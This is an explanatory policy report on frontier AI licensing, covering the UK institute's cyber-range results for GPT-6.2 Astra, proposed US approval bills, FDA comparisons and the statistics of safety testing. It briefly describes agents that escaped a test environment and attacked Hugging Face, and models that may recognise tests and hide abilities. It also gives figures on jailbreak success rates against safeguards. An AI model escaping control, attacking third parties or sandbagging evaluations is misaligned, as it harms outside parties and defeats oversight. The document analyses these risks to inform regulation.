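In its earlier ranges, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. As AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, the new one has stronger security and no planted route. The institute built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

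| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models in any run. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

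Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack by a member of the public. The institute tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so they didn't refuse. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might have noticed an intruder and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, so the times and costs may be too low.

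Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network. For a perfect score, the lower end of the Wilson interval, used earlier for medical devices, simplifies to:

*n ÷ (n + z²) = 12 ÷ (12 + 3.84) ≈ 76%*

GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore probably succeed at least three quarters of the time on Zero Energy under the same conditions. But all twelve runs used the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against other companies' networks.

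The comparison between models is more informative, since all three faced the same range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 64% less time than GPT-6 Astra. In April the institute had reported the first success on a much easier range, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy took longer to build than models took to achieve perfect scores on it, and the institute can now use it to distinguish between stronger models only by their speed and cost. It will have to keep building harder ranges.

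### What the result says about release

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it within days. The institute has no power to block a release, and the test had no threshold above which a model was too dangerous, so the model didn't pass or fail in a sense that affected its release.

OpenAI has such thresholds of its own. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and the institute says its results support the rating for both Astra models. This support is partial because a simulation without defenders only roughly resembles a well-protected target.

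Whether it was safe to release a model this capable depends mostly on the safeguards, which the test left out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is:

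*1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%*

The real chance could be much lower. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, OpenAI monitors accounts and tightens the rules for risky ones, and a single answer is far from a complete attack. Still, anyone deciding whether to release a model would need to know how long a skilled team took to defeat the full set of safeguards, as well as what the model could do without them. The American export controls had the opposite problem. Officials apparently acted because of a gap in the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the gap gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere.

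Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better or hide an ability, which makes a good result weaker evidence of safety. This matters less for Zero Energy, where the models showed a dangerous ability, than for a test that finds none.

### Which parts need to be secret

The best argument for secrecy is that developers who knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the scores would then mean little. Details of successful attacks could also help criminals. Developers are more willing to share an unreleased model with people who can keep a secret. The NSA also knows things about real attacks that no private auditor does. A voluntary scheme can change quickly, while a law that had named Zero Energy as the official test in November would have been out of date by December.

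These are all good reasons to hide the tasks, but not the procedure. A driving examiner can keep the route secret while everyone knows what counts as a serious error. The British institute published its test conditions, success rates, costs and an error in its own setup. This let outsiders judge how far to trust the results without giving readers a guide to attacking companies. The American government could publish who takes part, which risks it tests for, how it protects developers' secrets and what happens after a bad result.

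Whether to classify the threshold is harder to decide. Publishing the score might help a developer keep a model just below it, and might reveal something about how the NSA tests. But if it stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA sets it sensibly or applies it equally to every company. An independent reviewer with a security clearance, or a congressional committee, could check this without making the number public.

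Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the government's work. The framework's full text is not public, but according to an article hosted by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, what has leaked doesn't seem to cover many core safety concerns.

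Voluntary testing may not stay voluntary. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview together form a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. China's filing system has developed in a similar way. It isn't officially a licence, but few companies would risk launching without it. American developers that saw Anthropic lose its two newest models for 18 days have an obvious reason to accept any test the government suggests.

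The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI and Google had testing agreements before the export controls, so they might have shared their July models anyway. The request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners is stronger evidence, because it concerned who could use the model and not only who could test it. It is also unclear to what extent other governments will have to wait for the Americans. The order puts the US government ahead of the "trusted partners", and in August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as one. Britain evidently still had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

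If government testing now serves as informal permission to release a model, developers face many of the burdens of an approval regime without its protections. The FDA has to work through known questions before it refuses a device, and European notified bodies have to give detailed reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, got a letter on a Friday evening that gave no details. The company said it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bills in Congress that would require approval of frontier models could create such a process, depending on how much discretion they leave to officials.

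## Proposals to require government approval of frontier models

Three proposals in Congress would give the US Commerce Department legal power to keep a dangerous frontier model off the market. None has become law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### The three federal proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force, but they differ in when the government acts and who does the testing:

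| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
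| What the government can do | Withhold approval | Block a release, or halt a model in an emergency | Suspend or restrict a model for a limited time |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full approval regime, because developers would need permission for every release of an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would add legal protections that the current voluntary testing lacks. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that rejects an application must normally give its reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision unless Congress has ruled out review.

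The SAFE AI Act would involve the government more deeply. Government evaluators would test models before a company's own staff used them and again before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, which METR investigated at Anthropic.

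The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this had been law in July, Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI over the attack by its escaped agents without showing that OpenAI had been careless. Liability doesn't require an official to predict what will go wrong, but it is a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier blueprint, treats liability as the source of consequences for developers who breach their other duties.

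Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That authority would start almost immediately, but most of the draft legislation's other measures would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, developers could release models without meeting its standards until December 2028.

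The FRONTIER Act imposes the lightest duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill but hasn't formally joined Rep. Trahan's revision (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*). The details below come from the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with the developer's size. All developers of these models must publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an independent verification organisation that is licensed by the Commerce Department and can see unredacted records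 at any time.

This organisation judges whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this standard is lenient. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and a successful model could easily bring in more than that. Most people would probably want a stricter rule for a risk this large.

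If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. A developer that defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

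The July version would also have made these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have invoked that clause against the June export controls on its models, although officials might have replied that they had imposed the controls for other reasons.

July's text barred states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. The November revision instead sets minimum federal standards that states can exceed, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself.

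The proposals also differ on whether private bodies or officials should do the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, favours licensed private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet and a paying market would attract people to invent them. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that the strength of a federal testing requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. Verifiers hired by developers would have the same conflict of interest as the factory auditors in Gujarat, though a government that can revoke their licences has some leverage.

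### Where a licence could attach

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two main approvals for the largest AI projects. A developer would need a regulator's permission to start a large training run and again to deploy the finished model. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after deployment.

A developer might plan to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. At the first approval stage, before training, there is no model to test, but the regulator can review the company's security, its forecasts based on smaller models and its plans for stopping if an early version shows a dangerous ability. It might approve the run on condition that the company tests the model every few weeks and reports the results.

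Six months later the company applies to release the model. The regulator can now examine test results for the model and its safeguards, and might allow release to vetted hospitals and security firms but not to the public. If the company later wants to let the model run its own software on customers' computers, the regulator has to decide whether the old approval still applies.

Between the two gates, the company's own staff will want to use the model, perhaps to help write its successor. Lawmakers could add a gate for internal use, as the SAFE AI Act draft does. Each gate would catch different dangers:

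| Permission needed for | What a refusal could prevent | Why the decision is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Theft or escape of a dangerous model, by never creating it | Nobody can test the model yet |
| Internal use | Sabotage by AI agents, or AI research that gets out of hand | Staff start using unfinished versions, so there is no obvious launch date |
| Release | Misuse by customers | Someone may already have stolen the model, or staff may have used it for months |
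| A later change | New risks from extra tools, further training or weaker safeguards | Developers make changes constantly |

The regulator could handle later changes to a model by borrowing the FDA's method of approving a plan in advance and letting the maker carry it out. That won't work once a developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can then alter the model and nobody can recall the copies. The regulator's last chance to intervene with such models is before their release.

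Salvador identifies five main difficulties: stopping developers from deploying without permission, deciding what counts as ready for deployment, getting reliable results from experiments, letting safe models leave the process early, and keeping the burden low. Letting safe models leave early is important because a regulator that spends months on harmless models will have less time for dangerous ones.

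### Carpenter and Ezell's analysis

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined these ideas in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments followed by a government decision that depends at least partly on the results.

An approval system needs both clear testing requirements and the power to block a release. Britain's AI Security Institute runs demanding experiments but can't refuse a release. With the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the government made a decision without setting out what evidence would satisfy it. A company that knows what it has to test, and that a bad result will keep its product off the market, has a reason to drop weak products early and to run tests it would otherwise skip.

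Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying drug regulation would work badly for frontier AI. One problem is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule, at a particular dose, for a particular disease. A language model can write poems, diagnose illnesses and attack computer networks, and its behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards. If one company trains a model, a second adapts it for banks and a third connects it to payment systems, it also isn't obvious which should apply for approval, or for what.

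They also point to deep uncertainty, where people can't put sensible probabilities on the possible outcomes or even list them. Drug reviewers don't know whether a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know to check for it, how to check, and roughly how often similar medicines have done it. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents that escape their developer's control.

AI models can also harm people who don't use them. A drug's side effects mostly hurt the patient who takes it, so researchers can limit the damage by starting with a few dozen volunteers. But a model that helps one user design a virus could harm millions of other people, so a small trial isn't necessarily safe.

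An AI system can cause harm before it is ready to sell, whereas a drug does nothing until someone takes it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. A rule that applied only to sales would not have covered that attack.

Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving testing methods. The FDA's powers also grew in steps. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Congress did not require the agency's explicit approval, or proof that the drug worked, until 1962. Like the 1938 law, the FRONTIER Act lets developers go ahead until the government objects, while the MONITOR Act resembles the 1962 law.

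American drug regulation took 24 years to make that step, which is far too long for frontier AI. But a regulator could start with the dangers it can test for best. The British institute's simulated networks already provide usable evidence about cyberattacks, so a licence covering only cyber risks looks more feasible than one covering every catastrophic risk.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a regulator asks for proof that a model almost never does something dangerous, and the developer runs *n* trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is:

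*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The limit of 3/*n* at 95% confidence, used earlier for aviation software, comes from setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is roughly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

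| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Cost at $168 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $500 million |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the British cyber test cost $168. Many tests are much cheaper, but tests of long tasks, where an agent has the most opportunity to cause trouble, tend to be expensive.

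A developer could also keep testing new versions of a model until one passed. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the company tested ten slightly different versions, all equally bad, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. A regulator would therefore need to see every attempt. Drug regulation partly addresses this problem through a 2007 law that requires companies to register most clinical trials publicly, which makes it harder to hide trials with bad results.

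Even an honestly reported count can mislead if the trials resemble each other. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 100 repeats of 30 scenarios, and the model always behaved the same way within a scenario. The developer would have only 30 independent results, and the failure rate could be almost 10%.

The calculation is even less reliable for misuse, because attackers don't choose requests at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who searches for weaknesses can find that wording and post it online, where anyone can copy it and succeed every time.

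The 3/*n* limit also applies only to uses that resemble the trials. It may not hold after the developer gives the model a new tool or lets it work for a week instead of an hour, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal these failures.

### Would approval cost more than it saved?

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Economists have made this argument about drug regulation for decades. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, says that people who die waiting for a drug fill an "invisible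 graveyard", because nobody can identify them.

Defenders of the FDA usually mention thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to accept the drug's application as complete, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects that it caused in more than 10,000 children elsewhere. The FDA also reviewed about 3,400 products sold before 1962 and found that roughly 1,050 didn't work. Part of the fall in new drugs may therefore have been a fall in ineffective ones, although Peltzman doubted that this explained much of it.

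Later evidence supports both sides. After a 1992 law used company fees to speed up drug reviews, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

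These figures support fast reviews of drugs, where a mistaken approval usually does limited harm before someone notices. They are weaker evidence for fast reviews of frontier models, because a mistaken approval could do much greater harm that can't be reversed. Delay could still lead to deaths if the model would have helped to find treatments. That risk is a reason to require licenses only for models with dangerous abilities and to give the regulator enough staff to decide quickly, but it doesn't justify releasing those models untested.

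### Capture and the advantage to incumbents

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics of the FDA see a sign of this in the fees that drug companies pay towards the review of their products. Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act might be at greater risk of industry influence because they would work inside the companies, as would evaluators under California's ASSURE Act.

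Carpenter's research offers a partial reply. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he attributes much of the FDA's behaviour to concern for its reputation among doctors, scientists and the public. An approved drug that kills people visibly damages the agency, while a good drug that arrives late usually doesn't, so reviewers have a reason to be strict. This makes capture less likely and delay more likely. He also showed in a 2004 article that a regulator can favour early and familiar applicants without being captured, because it already knows more about them.

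Critics argue that licensing would favour large companies over start-ups, whatever its intent. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of models would concentrate power in the companies that obtained licences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, warned in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limiting who may have powerful AI would reduce competition and leave society dependent on a few systems. Suspicion of the big companies' motives is understandable, since Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023.

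The FRONTIER Act tries to protect competition by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion. Start-ups and other small companies therefore avoid those duties even if their models are dangerous. A regulator could close this gap by basing the duties on a model's abilities instead, and could protect competition by paying for small applicants' tests.

### Retaliation and free speech

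Some observers suspected that the June export controls were retaliation against Anthropic. If they were, a licensing law would give officials more regular opportunities to retaliate. Drug regulation shows that politics can influence approvals. In 2009 a federal judge, Edward Korman, found that the FDA had delayed wider access to the emergency contraceptive Plan B under political pressure. In 2011 the Health Secretary overruled the agency's scientists' decision to let girls of any age buy it without a prescription. In 2013 Korman ordered the FDA to allow this, ten years after the original application to sell the drug without a prescription.

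The case supports both sides. A court could intervene because the FDA had a legal standard and a written record showing where officials had departed from it. Anthropic had nothing comparable in June. But a frontier model would be obsolete long before a ten-year dispute ended, so strict deadlines for appeals matter much more for AI than for drugs, and the FRONTIER Act's expiring orders are one of its best features.

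Requiring government approval may also conflict with free speech protections. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the US Constitution protects at least much of what AI systems write, partly because users have a right to receive it. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

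Supporters of licensing can reply that the government would be regulating what a model can do, much as the FDA regulates a drug and not the articles written about it. That distinction works for a model that breaks into computer networks, but less well for one that explains how to make a weapon, because the danger is in the text. It would fail completely if officials could refuse a model for the political views in its output, as China's tests allow.

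American courts have accepted some licensing of speech under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to justify a ban, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a court. The FRONTIER Act's hearing comes fairly close to meeting these conditions because the Commerce Secretary has to justify the order. However, the developer has to start the case, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to do so.
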